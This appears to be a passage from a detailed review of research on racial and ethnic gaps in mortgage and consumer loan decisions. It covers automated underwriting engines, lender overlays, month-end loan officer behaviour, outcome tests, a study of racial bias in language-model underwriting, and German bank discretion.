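Bhutta and colleagues therefore use the underlying numbers next, sorting applicants into narrow cells by credit score (mostly in steps of 10 points), debt-to-income ratio (in single points between 30% and 60%) and loan-to-value ratio. They then adjust for income, loan size, co-borrowers, the lender, and the county and month. This cuts the Black–White gap from 4.3 points to 2.0, a drop they attribute to overlays on the recorded factors.

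The remaining two-point excess in denials amounts to about 13,500 of the 676,000 applications from Black borrowers over the two years. The equivalent figures are roughly 7,900 for Hispanic applicants and 5,800 for Asian applicants.

Lenders denied minority applicants more often than comparable White applicants, whether or not the engine had accepted them. Among applicants the engine accepted, the gap was 1.8 percentage points for Black applicants, 0.8 for Hispanic applicants and 1.3 for Asian applicants. Among those it did not accept, the gaps were 3.0, 2.0 and 2.8 points. Lenders were thus more likely to override the engine when it accepted a minority applicant, and less likely to override it when it did not. The second group is small, however, and about four-fifths of the excess denials of Black applicants were of people the engine had accepted.

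### The strictness test

The two obvious explanations for a 2-point gap are that lenders were biased and that minority applicants were weaker on something the records leave out.

Engines are not allowed to use race, or a stand-in such as neighbourhood, yet they turned down Black applicants 1.5 percentage points more often than White applicants with matching records. The engines must have been using facts missing from those records, such as savings in reserve or the details of a credit history. Controlling for the engine's verdict only partly makes up for the missing facts. If the engine accepts two months of reserves and a lender requires six, two applicants with the same verdict can still get different answers from that lender.

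Bhutta and colleagues tested whether such rules explain the excess denials by comparing the 100 largest lenders. They measured each lender's strictness by how much more or less often than the market average it declined White applicants with the same recorded characteristics. They used only White applicants so that bias against minorities could not affect the measure. Separately, they estimated each lender's excess denials of Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, allowing the weights on credit scores, debts and loan-to-value ratios to differ by lender.

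If minority applicants fall short more often on the missing factors, a lender that is strict on those factors will deny more of them, even if it applies the same rule to everyone. Excess denials should then rise with strictness, and they did, with correlations of 0.63 for Black applicants, 0.50 for Hispanic applicants and 0.65 for Asian applicants. Excess denials of Black applicants averaged 0.7 points among the most lenient third of lenders and 3.8 points among the strictest third.

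Riskier applicants do not seem to explain why some lenders look strict. White applicants at the strictest third of lenders had slightly higher credit scores than those at the most lenient third (718 against 712, a difference that could be chance) and borrowed a smaller share of the home's value (82% against 86%). The engines' own unexplained denials were no more common at the strictest lenders. Lenders that were strict with White applicants were also strict with Black applicants, and with applicants who had lower incomes and lower scores.

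In a December 2021 draft, Bhutta and colleagues acknowledged that they had no evidence on whether the extra strictness kept out bad loans. They later added a check using payment records from Ginnie Mae, the government agency that guarantees securities backed by FHA and VA loans. They matched these records to 48 lenders that had bundled more than 75% of the FHA and VA loans they originated into these securities and had originated at least 75% of the loans they bundled. The stricter lenders had a smaller share of loans that fell 60 days behind within a year. The relationship was weaker but still visible after adjusting for credit scores, debts and loan-to-value ratios, so strict lenders seem to have been screening for real risks that HMDA data do not include.

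The check compares only whole lenders, so it cannot show that the Black applicants whom strict lenders refused were riskier than the White applicants they accepted, which is the comparison that matters for bias. The first year of many 2019 loans also overlapped with the pandemic, when job losses had a lot to do with who missed payments.

### Would bias produce the same pattern?

To a large extent, yes. The test measures gaps in percentage points, and percentage points stretch as the underlying denial rate goes up.

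Suppose the data omit no risk factors and bias raises a Black applicant's odds of denial by 22% at every lender. A lender that denies 4.5% of White applicants would deny 5.4% of otherwise identical Black applicants, a gap of 0.9 points. A lender that denies 17.6% of White applicants would deny 20.7%, a gap of 3.1 points. The gap is smaller at the more lenient lender because fewer of its applicants are close to being denied.

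Those two base rates are roughly the real ones. The average denial rate for White applicants was 8%, and the rate was 3.5 points lower at the most lenient third of lenders and 9.6 points higher at the strictest third. Bhutta and colleagues found gaps of 0.7 points at the lenient lenders and 3.8 points at the strict ones. Uniform bias would thus reproduce most of the pattern, including the near-zero gap at lenient lenders. The real gap grows a bit faster than in this example, but a bias that was somewhat worse at strict lenders would account for the difference.

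The Black–White gap was also wider for types of loan that lenders declined more often. It was 1.7 points on home purchases, where lenders declined 6.6% of all applications. It was 2.3 points on ordinary refinancings, where they declined 13.9%, and 2.8 points on cash-out refinancings, where they declined 19.8%. Denial rates don't fully explain the differences, though. The gap was 2.7 points in the Midwest and 1.4 in the West, but lenders declined almost the same share of applications in both regions.

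The same caution applies to another of the paper's tests. Fintech lenders take applications online and have little personal contact with borrowers, so if face-to-face prejudice caused excess denials, fintechs should have a smaller gap. But for home purchase loans of the kind that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy, the Black–White gap was 2.3 percentage points at fintechs and 1.5 points across all lenders. Fintechs also declined a larger share of applicants (9.0% against 5.1%), and relative to those rates the gaps are about the same size. This still counts against personal contact as the main cause, but it does not mean that fintechs treat Black applicants worse than other lenders do.

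Two more tests looked for excess denials in places where prejudice would be more likely to affect decisions. The gaps were no larger in counties where four lenders dominate the market, although lenders should lose less money by discriminating where competition is weak. They were slightly larger in areas where people made more racially charged Google searches, but so were the engines' own unexplained gaps, and the engines are not given applicants' race.

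The engine evidence is therefore the best argument for the authors' reading. It is direct because it does not depend on how gaps scale, but it covers only Black applicants. For Hispanic and Asian applicants, the engines' unexplained gap was close to zero, yet excess denials tracked lender strictness about as closely, and the correlation was highest for Asian applicants. Missing factors that the engines weigh cannot easily explain that, though they might if the groups differ only in a range that satisfies the engine but not a strict lender, such as two to six months of reserves. Otherwise the cause must be bias or something the engines don't judge. Bhutta and colleagues noted in the 2021 draft that they could not distinguish overlays on the engines' factors from other things lenders consider.

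Lenders must give a reason for every denial, and for all three groups "verification" and "incomplete application" made up a substantial share of the excess denials. These problems mostly surface after the engine has run, which would explain why the engine shows no gap. For Black applicants, lenders also often cited credit history or debts, even though the comparison already holds credit scores and debt ratios fixed. That could be innocent, since a score does not capture everything in a credit report, but Bhutta and colleagues suggest that regulators look harder at lenders that do it.

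Lenders may cause some paperwork problems. In a national survey of people who had recently taken out mortgages, Black borrowers were 9.6 percentage points more likely than similar White borrowers to have had to redo paperwork because of processing delays, against an average of 21%, and 4.5 points more likely to have had their closing postponed. Black and Asian borrowers were less often very satisfied with their lender. The survey covered only people who got their loans, but if staff gave similar service to applicants who failed, some files may be marked "incomplete" because nobody followed up on missing documents.

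Given the strictness test, the 2-point gap probably overstates disparate treatment of Black applicants, though these records can't show by how much. The evidence of overstatement is weaker for Hispanic and Asian applicants. The average is also a poor guide to any one lender. For each minority group, at least 85 of the 100 largest lenders had positive excess denials, and at least ten had estimates of 4 points or more.

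### Overlays as a problem in their own right

If overlays explain the departures, the legal question is disparate impact, and the lender comparison roughly indicates the size of the burden. Moving from the most lenient third of lenders to the strictest raised the chance of denial by about 13 percentage points for a White applicant and by nearly 18 points for a Black applicant with the same recorded characteristics. The difference suggests that strictness was not neutral in effect.

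The Ginnie Mae check gives lenders some support for a business-necessity defence, although the government bears most of the loss on those loans. It cannot settle the matter, because a disparate-impact case is usually about a particular rule, and Bhutta and colleagues can tell that a lender is strict but not which rule makes it so. A minimum credit score and a requirement for six months of savings might have the same effect on defaults but very different effects on who gets a loan.

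Because the comparison adjusts for the lender, the 2-point figure also leaves out any disadvantage to Black applicants from ending up at stricter lenders.

### Boston in 1990

The usual benchmark is *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, by Munnell, Browne and colleagues, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston issued in 1992 and the *American Economic Review* published in revised form in 1996. HMDA records then had no credit histories or debt ratios, and lenders said these would explain why they turned down minority applicants so much more often. So the economists asked Boston-area lenders which facts they used in their decisions, then collected those facts for every Black and Hispanic applicant in 1990 and for a random sample of 3,300 White applicants.

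The lenders were partly right. According to the Boston Fed (2020), the additional facts cut the gap in denial rates from 18 percentage points to just over 8. Lenders declined 28% of the minority applicants and would have declined 20% of White applicants with the same characteristics.

Critics objected that the study omitted variables, used the wrong statistical model, contained data errors and ignored racial differences in foreclosures. In a reply, *Mortgage Lending in Boston?*, Browne and a co-author of the original study reworked the analysis to address the concerns of some of the strongest critics and still found that race mattered. But Harrison argued in 1998 that the gap disappears once the analysis includes further variables.

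The 2018–2019 gap is about a quarter of the Boston gap in percentage points, and it is also much smaller in relative terms. In Boston, minority applicants were denied about 40% more often than their characteristics implied. In 2018 and 2019, lenders declined 18% of Black applicants when about 16% would have matched their treatment of White applicants, which is roughly an eighth more. Better controls are unlikely to explain the improvement, because the Boston economists had unusually detailed files.

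Bhutta and colleagues credit better compliance with fair-lending law. Over the same decades, however, lenders moved from reading each file by hand to running it through an engine, and by 2018 their decisions matched the engine's 91% of the time. They had less discretion to abuse than in 1990. Comparing two dates cannot show how much of the change came from better compliance and how much from the software, and the Boston study covered only one city.

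### What the records leave out

The records leave out people whom loan officers discourage from applying. If officers discourage more Black borrowers, those who do apply may be unusually strong applicants, in which case the excess denials will understate bias. Bhutta and colleagues looked for this by comparing the number of mortgage applications in the middle of 2020 with the number of credit checks that lenders ran when people started shopping for a loan. Few applications per credit check would suggest that borrowers were dropping out or being discouraged.

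Borrowers with low scores did drop out more, to a similar extent in each group. Black borrowers with scores under 680 were somewhat more likely than White ones to go on to apply, and Hispanic borrowers at every score level were somewhat less likely. That is mildly reassuring about Black applicants. But the data on credit checks cover only people who already had a mortgage, so first-time buyers are missing, and 2020 was a refinancing boom, when most applicants already knew how to get a loan. The economists also compared only totals, because they could not follow individual borrowers from credit check to application.

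The study relies on the recorded numbers, so if staff give minority applicants less help in documenting their income, the regression counts the resulting denials as justified. To test for this, Bhutta and colleagues compared the incomes that borrowers reported in the survey with the incomes that lenders had used. About 39% of White borrowers reported a higher income bracket than their lender had used, against 38% of Black, 35% of Hispanic and 33% of Asian borrowers. If lenders had been understating minority incomes, the last three figures should have been higher than the first. Again, though, the comparison covers only people whose applications succeeded.

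The count also depends on how an application ends. The sample includes files that the lender denies as incomplete but excludes those it closes because the borrower never finished. If an officer talks someone into withdrawing after a bad appraisal, the records contain no override.

Including applications with no engine verdict raises the raw Black–White gap from 9 points to nearly 12, because lenders declined most of these applications and a larger share of them came from minority applicants. With the full set of other controls, including them raises the gap only from 2.4 points to 2.7.

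### Later work with the same fields

Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024), economists at the OCC, reached a less reassuring conclusion in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, which covers a wider range of mortgages from the same two years. They found approval gaps that remained "economically meaningful" after controls. They also found that even a missing factor as closely tied to both approval and race as the credit score is would not fully explain the gaps.

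This finding is compatible with that of Bhutta and colleagues, who asked a different question. Missing factors can account for part of a gap without being strong enough to remove it. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev do not treat the remaining gap as proof of discrimination either, and describe their results as suggesting an upper limit on its effect across the market. They also report that Ky and Lim found similar denial gaps in conventional purchase loans from 2018 to 2020, and that Popick found similar gaps in 2020 applications, with larger ones among FHA loans.

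The most recent figures come from the public files and run to 2024. In *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data*, García and Garriga (2026) found that in 2024 lenders declined 14.0% of the Black home purchase applicants whom an engine had approved, compared with 11.0% of Hispanic, 8.1% of Asian and 5.3% of White applicants. After controls, and among applicants at the same lender, the denial rate for engine-approved applicants was 6.6 percentage points higher for Black applicants than for White ones, and 3.5 points higher for Hispanic applicants than for White ones. They attribute these gaps to lenders' discretion beyond the engine's recommendation.

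That reading is too strong, mainly because the public files have no credit scores. Using only the fields that existed before 2018, Bhutta and colleagues also found a large Black–White gap, 8.4 points, and adding credit scores alone reduced it to 5.0 points. Among engine-approved applicants, their full controls left a gap of 1.8 points. García and Garriga partly concede this. They calculate that missing factors with about a third of the influence of the recorded ones could account for the whole Black–White gap in denials, and they call that plausible.

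Their figures for unfavourable verdicts need even more care. They show lenders declining only 9.1% of White applicants with a "refer" or "caution" verdict, while the confidential records for 2018 and 2019 show a denial rate of about 60% for all applicants with an unfavourable verdict. Lenders' habits are unlikely to have changed that much. The overall White denial rate in the 2024 data was 12.1%, higher than the rate for either approved or referred applicants, so many denials must belong to applications with some other verdict or none. The low-side override rate these numbers imply, above 90%, is not usable.

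Median rates on new purchase loans to White borrowers rose from 4.75% in 2018 to 6.62% in 2024. García and Garriga illustrate the effect of higher rates with a borrower who earns $6,000 a month, owes $500 a month on other debts and wants a $400,000 mortgage. Her debts would take 36.4% of her income at an interest rate of 3% and 52.7% at 7%. In 2024 denial rates jumped by 15 to 17 percentage points at a debt-to-income ratio of 50%, the highest that Desktop Underwriter can approve, so lenders appear to follow the engine closely on that factor. Higher rates push more applicants towards that ratio, where both engines and overlays reject applicants. The override rates of 2018 and 2019 may therefore not hold for today's applicants, and the 2024 figures predate Fannie Mae's removal of its 620 minimum credit score.

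## Other tests for bias, in loan officers and in the engines

Skeptics can always attribute the two-point excess of denials among Black applicants to another risk factor missing from the records, rather than to race. Some economists have therefore looked for comparisons in which the missing factors cancel out. They compare the same lenders at different times of the month, applicants assigned by chance to strict or lenient employees, or the repayment of borrowers who were barely approved. Researchers can test software more simply, by changing the race on a file and running it again.

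### The end of the month

Lenders mostly pay loan officers by volume, and many set a monthly minimum. One sample contract requires three loans or $600,000 a month. An officer who is short of the minimum late in the month has a good reason to try to save any application that could still be approved. Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu (2026), in *Temporal Focal Points and Economic Outcomes*, used this month-end deadline to study the gap in approval rates between Black and White applicants.

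They argue that if the gap changes over the month, the reason should lie in how people handle the files, because the engine applies the same standard all month and the mix of applicants hardly changes. In the confidential HMDA records for 2018 to 2022, Black borrowers filed about 7% of applications on every day of the month, and the shares of applicants with low credit scores or small down payments were also nearly constant. Any risk factors missing from the records should be missing to the same degree all month.

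Lenders closed 80% more loans on the last day of the month than on the first, and the raw gap fell from about 15 percentage points in the first week to about 8 on the last day.

*Using High-Frequency Evaluations to Estimate Discrimination*, an early version of this work from 2021, used records from 1994 to 2018, which lack credit scores and loan-to-value ratios. It estimated that officers' subjective judgement lowered Black applicants' approval rates by 3.5% to 5%, which would be at least half of the gap. But a gap measured without credit scores and leverage is bound to look too big. The 2026 version adds both, along with the engine's verdict. All the figures below are in percentage points and allow for income, the size and type of loan, the county and the lender.

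| Further controls | Gap in the first week | Gap in the last week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 5.5 |
| Engine's verdict | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| Credit score, loan-to-value and debt-to-income ratios | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| All of these, and which engine | 2.4 | 0.0 |

The objection was right about the size of the starting gap, nearly three-quarters of which disappears with the extra controls. The argument rests on the narrowing over the month, which shrinks much less, from 3.4 points to 2.4. That is worth about 25 points of credit score to an applicant. But if lenders were deciding the same mix of files in the last week as in the first, the extra controls should barely change the narrowing. Either the mix shifts a little or the smaller sample in the lower rows accounts for the drop.

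The dates are a more awkward problem, because HMDA gives the day an approved loan closed, not the day the underwriter approved it. Borrowers have a reason to close late in the month, because they then prepay less interest (the median saving is about $460), but refusals don't follow this pattern. Approval rates therefore rise at month-end for every group, and that alone narrows the gap between groups. In the economists' example, a lender approves 100 of 160 Black applicants and 700 of 840 White ones, a gap of 20.8 points. If closings rise by 30% in each group and refusals stay the same, the gap falls to 18.2 points.

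Giacoletti and colleagues respond with several findings. Black borrowers' share of new loans also rises in the last week of the month, by 5% to 7% of its usual level. Black borrowers respond no more than others to the interest saving. The narrowing is 0.5 to 1 point larger for officers who had a poor previous month, and up to 1 point larger at lenders that shed weak performers faster. Even under a harsh assumption about borrowers' unmeasured motives, 1.3 of the 2.4 points of narrowing remain.

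The month-end effect could also come from changes in closing dates that don't affect who gets a loan. An officer under pressure might pull next week's closings forward. Black borrowers also face more postponed closings, as the national survey showed, and that could push more of their loans to the end of the month. The effect probably reflects both these date changes and approvals of applicants who would otherwise have been refused, and nobody has yet separated the two.

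### Who handles the file

The same records show roughly how much approval depends on the individual officer. Among applicants with the same recorded characteristics, in the same county and month, the approval rate was about 17 percentage points lower for an officer a quarter of the way up the range than for one three-quarters of the way up. Part of that spread comes from lenders' policies and part from chance, because some officers handle few files. It is still large given that officers at most lenders do not formally decide applications.

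Frame, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Minority Representation at Mortgage Lenders*, matched applications to loan officers to test whether the officer's background made a difference. Minority borrowers were less likely than White borrowers to complete an application, to have a completed one approved, and to take up the loan. These gaps were smaller when the officer also belonged to a minority. In a draft of the study, minority applicants were about 5 percentage points less likely to end up with a loan than White applicants who had the same White officer. With minority officers, that gap was 2 to 4 points smaller, and the gap in approvals alone was 1 to 2 points smaller.

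Because the comparison is between two gaps, any average weakness among minority applicants that the records miss appears in both gaps and cancels out. The effect of sorting does not cancel out, since better-prepared minority borrowers may seek out minority officers or be sent to them by friends. But according to *Big Mortgage Data* (Warren 2024), a university summary of the research, the effect was strongest among people who had low incomes, had less education or did not speak English, especially at smaller banks. An officer's help with documents should matter most to those applicants.

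Minority borrowers who worked with minority officers also defaulted less. This is evidence against favouritism, since officers who were merely lenient towards their own group would have made more bad loans. Minority officers may understand these applicants' circumstances better, or safer minority borrowers may be more likely to end up with minority officers. Few minority borrowers can get such a match. Vickery (2022) noted in a discussion of the draft that minority officers handled 15% of loans when minorities made up 39% of the US population.

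### Repayment, and why averages mislead

An older test, dating to the economist Gary Becker's work in 1957, is based on repayment. A lender prejudiced against a group turns away some applicants from that group who are good risks, so those it barely approves should repay better than barely approved borrowers from other groups. If the lender holds everyone to one standard, borrowers at the threshold should repay equally well regardless of group. The researcher does not need to know which facts the lender considered.

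The hard part is finding the people at the threshold. Average default rates are easier to get, and they can point the wrong way. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose chance of default is below 10%, and it receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups (the numbers are invented):

| Chance of default | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 800 | 300 |
| 6% | 100 | 400 |
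| 9% | 100 | 300 |

The lender approves everybody. It has treated White and Black borrowers identically, yet 3.1% of the White borrowers default and 5.7% of the Black borrowers do. Now suppose it becomes prejudiced and lowers the maximum default risk it accepts from Black applicants to 7%. It refuses the 300 in the bottom row, and the other 700 default at a rate of 4.3%, which is still above the White rate. Anyone comparing average default rates would conclude that the lender was being lenient toward Black applicants, when it had refused 300 whom it would have accepted had they been White. The prejudice shows in the borrowers nearest the threshold, because the riskiest White borrowers it accepts have a 9% chance of default, compared with 6% for the riskiest Black borrowers.

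Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality, because the average includes people who were never close to the line. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, used 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina to show that the problem produces misleading results in practice as well as in theory. In lending, *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) puts the default rate of marginal borrowers 1 to 6 points above the average for their own group. It also reports that marginal borrowers in different groups defaulted at similar rates, so Becker's test shows no sign of bias.

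### Strict and lenient examiners

A British lender of high-cost loans unintentionally created something close to an experiment. Its branches assigned each first-time applicant by blind rotation to an examiner of the same nationality, who quickly approved or rejected the application based on standard credit information and a short conversation. Examiners could not change the loan's amount or price. Some were stricter than others, so whether a borderline applicant got a loan depended on whose turn it was.

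Suppose a strict examiner approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and a lenient one approves 700 of a similar 1,000. If the lenient examiner would also have approved everyone the strict one did, the extra 100 loans are the marginal ones, and the difference in total profit divided by 100 is the average profit on a marginal loan. Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, made a more careful version of this calculation for each group, counting all the later cash flows from each borrower.

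The lender earned nearly four times as much from marginal immigrant applicants as from marginal native-born ones, a difference of £570. It earned £347 more from marginal older applicants than from marginal younger ones. The lender was giving up profit by refusing similar immigrant and older applicants, which is bias in Becker's sense. There was no difference between men and women. A plain comparison of averages would have found much less bias against immigrant or older applicants.

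The evidence suggests that the bias came from the examiners' incentives rather than from prejudice. The lender judged examiners on whether borrowers defaulted early, and by that measure the bias disappeared. Immigrant and older borrowers were more likely to default early than others who were worth the same to the lender over time, so examiners who wanted a good record had a reason to avoid lending to them, whatever they thought of these groups.

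Dobbie and colleagues then compared the examiners with a machine-learning rule that predicted long-run profit. The rule would have earned about 61% more per applicant on the marginal decisions and 21% more over all applicants, and it would have removed the bias. But much of that advantage may come from giving the rule a better target rather than from taking people out of the decision, because the examiners' choices closely matched those of a data-based rule for minimising early default.

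### One applicant, two lenders

US mortgage lenders do not assign applications by rotation, so researchers have to find borderline applicants some other way. In *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2025) first matched HMDA applications to large loan servicers' payment records, yielding 39.3 million loans made between 2004 and 2021. Within two years, 8.3% of the Black borrowers had fallen at least 90 days behind, compared with 2.3% of the White borrowers.

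Those are averages, and credit scores did not help to identify borrowers at the margin between approval and refusal, because Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers at every score. Instead the economists looked for people who had filed two nearly identical applications and received one approval and one refusal, since they must be near that margin. HMDA data has no names, so an algorithm grouped applications that matched almost exactly. Nobody can take out two first mortgages on one home, so any pair in which both loans were made had to be a false match. The economists used the frequency of such pairs to estimate that more than 92% of the algorithm's matches were correct.

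Marginal Black and Hispanic borrowers defaulted more often than marginal White ones, the opposite of what a stricter standard for minorities would produce. For Black borrowers this held in 28 of the 29 states with enough cases, although a state needed only five Black borrowers who defaulted to be included. The sample also leaves out anyone who gave up after the first refusal.

Elzayn and colleagues do not conclude that lenders favour minorities. Lenders care about more than default, especially when they sell the loan and pass on most of the risk. They may also rely on models that underestimate the risk of Black applicants. The economists' own default model, which used many borrower and loan characteristics but not race, also underestimated that risk.

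They also ran a test that seems to contradict the first. Among people who had applied more than once, got a loan and kept up the payments, Black borrowers were 6 percentage points less likely to have had every application approved. That was unfair to the people refused, but a lender using the same risk threshold for everyone would produce the same pattern if more of one group's good borrowers looked risky on paper. The test at the margin is better evidence on whether lenders apply different standards, and in these data it doesn't support the idea that they are harder on Black applicants.

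### A lender with no one to override it

An underwriting model that never receives an applicant's race will return the same verdict for two identical files, but it can still predict too much or too little risk for a group. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) looked for this error at a US online platform that makes unsecured personal loans. Software made all the approval and pricing decisions there, so any bias they found came from the verdict alone.

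The study used 79,251 three-year loans from 2019. The platform set interest rates according to risk, which largely avoids the problem with averages. If it priced every loan correctly, riskier borrowers would default more often but pay higher rates, and each group would return about the same profit. The platform inferred race from names and addresses, and sex from first names.

Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3%, and loans to women 9.1%. The lender set higher target returns for riskier loans, and its targets for Black borrowers and men were among the highest, so their lower returns were not deliberate. Black borrowers and men got cheap loans relative to what they cost the lender, and women paid too much.

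The platform would not release its own risk score, so the researchers built a model from the same data. The model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of women. Adding race and sex to the model corrected both errors, but a lender that did this would break fair-lending law.

The test covers one lender and only the price paid by people who took a loan, not the treatment of those the software turned down. Three-year loans from 2019 also ran through the pandemic, when the gap in mortgage defaults between Black and White borrowers widened sharply, and that may explain some of the error. But the result is in the same direction as the one from the mortgage default model, which came from different data and a different kind of loan.

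### Language models as underwriters

Language models, by contrast, can respond to race directly if it is on the file. Mortgage engines such as Desktop Underwriter are not language models, but lenders have been exploring uses for language models. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, took real HMDA applications, assigned each one different races and credit scores, and asked several commercial models whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate.

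The researchers could see how the same file was treated when only the applicant's race changed, which nobody can do with a human underwriter. Because the Black and White versions were otherwise identical, they did not have to worry about missing risk factors.

The main model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, recommended approval for Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than for otherwise identical White applicants. Among applicants with low credit scores, the gap was 13.3 percentage points. A Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval as a White applicant. The model also suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants. Hispanic and older applicants also fared worse, though the gap was smaller for Hispanic applicants than for Black applicants. There was no strong evidence of a difference for Asian applicants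 or between men and women.

The researchers then added an instruction to "use no bias". The approval gap disappeared at every level of credit score, and the interest rate gap fell to 0.14 points. Such a simple fix is encouraging but also a little worrying, because the wording of a prompt can determine whether a lender breaks the law.

Every model in the study disadvantaged Black applicants, by differing amounts. The models date from mid-2024 or earlier, several generations ago, so the sizes of the gaps are no guide to current models. A sensible lender also wouldn't put race in the prompt. But a model that reads whole files will see names, addresses and letters from employers, and a lender can't assume that it will ignore what these suggest about race.

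GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the real lenders on 92.3% of applications. This is weak evidence of competence, because lenders approve most mortgage applications. In the 2018 and 2019 records that Bhutta and colleagues used, a program that approved everybody would have agreed with the lenders about 90% of the time.

### Do overrides add bias or remove it?

None of these studies follows individual overrides through to repayment, and most test a final decision that mixes the engine's part with the employee's. The month-end study comes closest to separating them because it controls for the engine's verdict. The 2.4-point gap at the start of the month therefore remains after the engine has run, and its disappearance by the end of the month suggests that lenders could avoid it. If shifted closing dates explain the change, the true gap is somewhere between zero and 2.4 points all month and could still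 come from risk factors missing from the records.

The findings on minority loan officers mostly concern what happens before an override is possible. An officer's help with the file can change the verdict, so override rates don't capture that help.

The British examiners had no engine to override, but their case shows when an override could remove bias. The most widely used credit scores predict serious delinquency within two years. An engine with a similarly short-run target would have made the same mistake about immigrants as the examiners, and an employee who overrode it to approve a marginal immigrant applicant would, on average, have been correcting that mistake.

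A race-blind model that underestimates the risk of Black borrowers creates the reverse problem. If underwriters decline more of the Black applicants it approves because their files show low savings or unstable income, the overrides may bring the two groups closer to one standard of risk while widening the gap in approvals. Declining applicants because they are Black is disparate treatment, even if the underwriters are right about average risk. An examiner cannot tell from default rates alone which reason the underwriters had.

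A language model that responds to race would make reviewers' work harder. With a gap of 8.5 points in approval rates, it would refuse about 85 more of every 1,000 Black applicants than if the same files were marked White. A reviewer who reads the refused files one at a time cannot tell which 85 they are, but the lender can find them by running every file twice, once marked Black and once marked White.

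## Bank loan records: whether discretion predicts repayment

A bank that keeps the loans it makes has records of what its scoring system recommended, what the employee decided and whether the borrower repaid, so it can check how some overrides turned out. Economists with access to such records have mostly found that loans approved on an employee's judgement perform about as well as the rest. But at one large bank that allowed no overrides, employees changed the figures on applications until the system approved them, and those loans defaulted more often.

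### A million applications at German savings banks

German savings banks each serve their own area, taking deposits and lending to households and small firms. In *Rules Versus Discretion in Bank Lending Decisions*, Steffen, Puri and Rocholl (2012) studied more than a million loan applications from the banks' customers, with records of which applications the banks accepted and how the loans performed.

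They looked for decisions that the scoring alone could not explain, above all approvals of people the scoring had rejected. *Does Discretion in Lending Increase Bank Risk?* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2012), which studies business customers of the same group of banks, summarises an earlier version of the research. Among applications that the financial scoring had rejected, officers were more likely to approve existing customers and people with weaker credit.

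Steffen and colleagues describe discretion as widespread and economically significant. It mattered most for customers who already had a relationship with the bank and for those of medium credit quality. Both patterns make sense because an employee who has dealt with someone for years may know things that aren't on the application form, and that knowledge is most likely to change the decision on a borderline applicant.

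Officers relied mainly on soft information for customers with no credit history, many of them young, and mainly on hard information, such as heavy use of a credit line, for customers with a history. So much of what looks like personal judgement was officers interpreting recorded facts differently from the engine, and a bank could in principle build that interpretation into the engine.

Steffen and colleagues found no evidence that the loans officers approved at their discretion performed any differently from other loans.

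When loans approved by override default at the same rate as loans the rules accepted, that can count in the loan officers' favour, because the rules would have refused those borrowers. Suppose 3% of the borrowers a bank's rules accept default, and 8% of those the rules decline would default if they got a loan. Officers approve 1,000 of the declined applicants. If they chose at random, about 80 would default. If only 30 default, the same 3% rate as other borrowers, the officers have avoided about 50 defaults by choosing well, and the bank has gained 1,000 customers who are as likely to repay as its others.

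How well the officers did depends on what the "other loans" are. If they are the whole loan book, equal default rates are impressive. If they are loans to people with similar scores, equal rates mean only that the officers' judgement neither added to the score nor detracted from it. Officers would also look good if the rules were too strict for everyone near the cutoff, and the repayment records of approved loans cannot rule that out. Discretion did no harm on any of these readings, and with this many applications a large difference in defaults would have been hard to miss.

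### A test for the whole rating system

*Bounds for rating override rates* (Tasche, 2012) proposes a broader test that covers both upgrades and downgrades. Overrides should not reduce the system's discriminatory power, which is its ability to rank borrowers who will repay above those who won't. One common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen borrower who repays ranks above a randomly chosen one who doesn't.

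Suppose a model ranks five borrowers from safest to riskiest, and they turn out to be good, good, bad, good and bad, in that order. There are six ways to pair a good borrower with a bad one, and the model ranks the good borrower as safer in five of them, or 83%. If an officer recognizes that the fourth borrower is sound and moves her above the third, all six pairs are ranked correctly. If the officer instead moves the last borrower to the top, perhaps after a persuasive phone call, only two pairs are ranked correctly, or 33%, which is worse than the 50% expected from a random ranking.

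Tasche notes that banks generally expect overrides to improve ratings but that the evidence is mixed. He quotes a 2012 study that found loan officers' widespread use of discretion "may not result in more accurate assessments of the creditworthiness of borrowers".

### Small firms, where the accounts say less

The evidence from business lending is more favourable to discretion. It may not apply to consumer lending, because a small firm's accounts often give a poor picture of its prospects and an officer can learn a lot by meeting the owner.

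Gropp and colleagues studied 77,364 credit ratings of 60,696 firms that borrowed from German savings banks between 2002 and 2006. All the banks used the same rating program, which scored firms from 1 (the best) to 21. A later version of the study, *Hidden Gems and Borrowers with Dirty Little Secrets* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2013), explains how they measured soft information. The program gave each firm one rating based only on its financial statements and a final rating that also reflected what else the bank knew. If the final rating was better, the bank knew something good that the accounts did not show.

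Firms that the banks had upgraded in this way were no more likely to default than other firms. The 2012 version reports that upgraded firms defaulted less than the baseline and downgraded firms defaulted more. Gropp and colleagues conclude that officers used soft information too cautiously. Suppose a firm's accounts imply a 4% chance of default, and an officer moves it to a grade where 3% of firms default. If firms upgraded like this default only 2% of the time, the officer was right to upgrade it and should have upgraded it further.

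The economists also tested for loan officer capture, in which an officer grows close to a borrower and stops judging the firm soundly. If capture were common, upgraded firms should have defaulted more often, but they didn't. Capture may have been less likely at these savings banks than elsewhere, though, because commissions were only about 2% of regular staff costs, so officers gained little by pushing a weak loan through.

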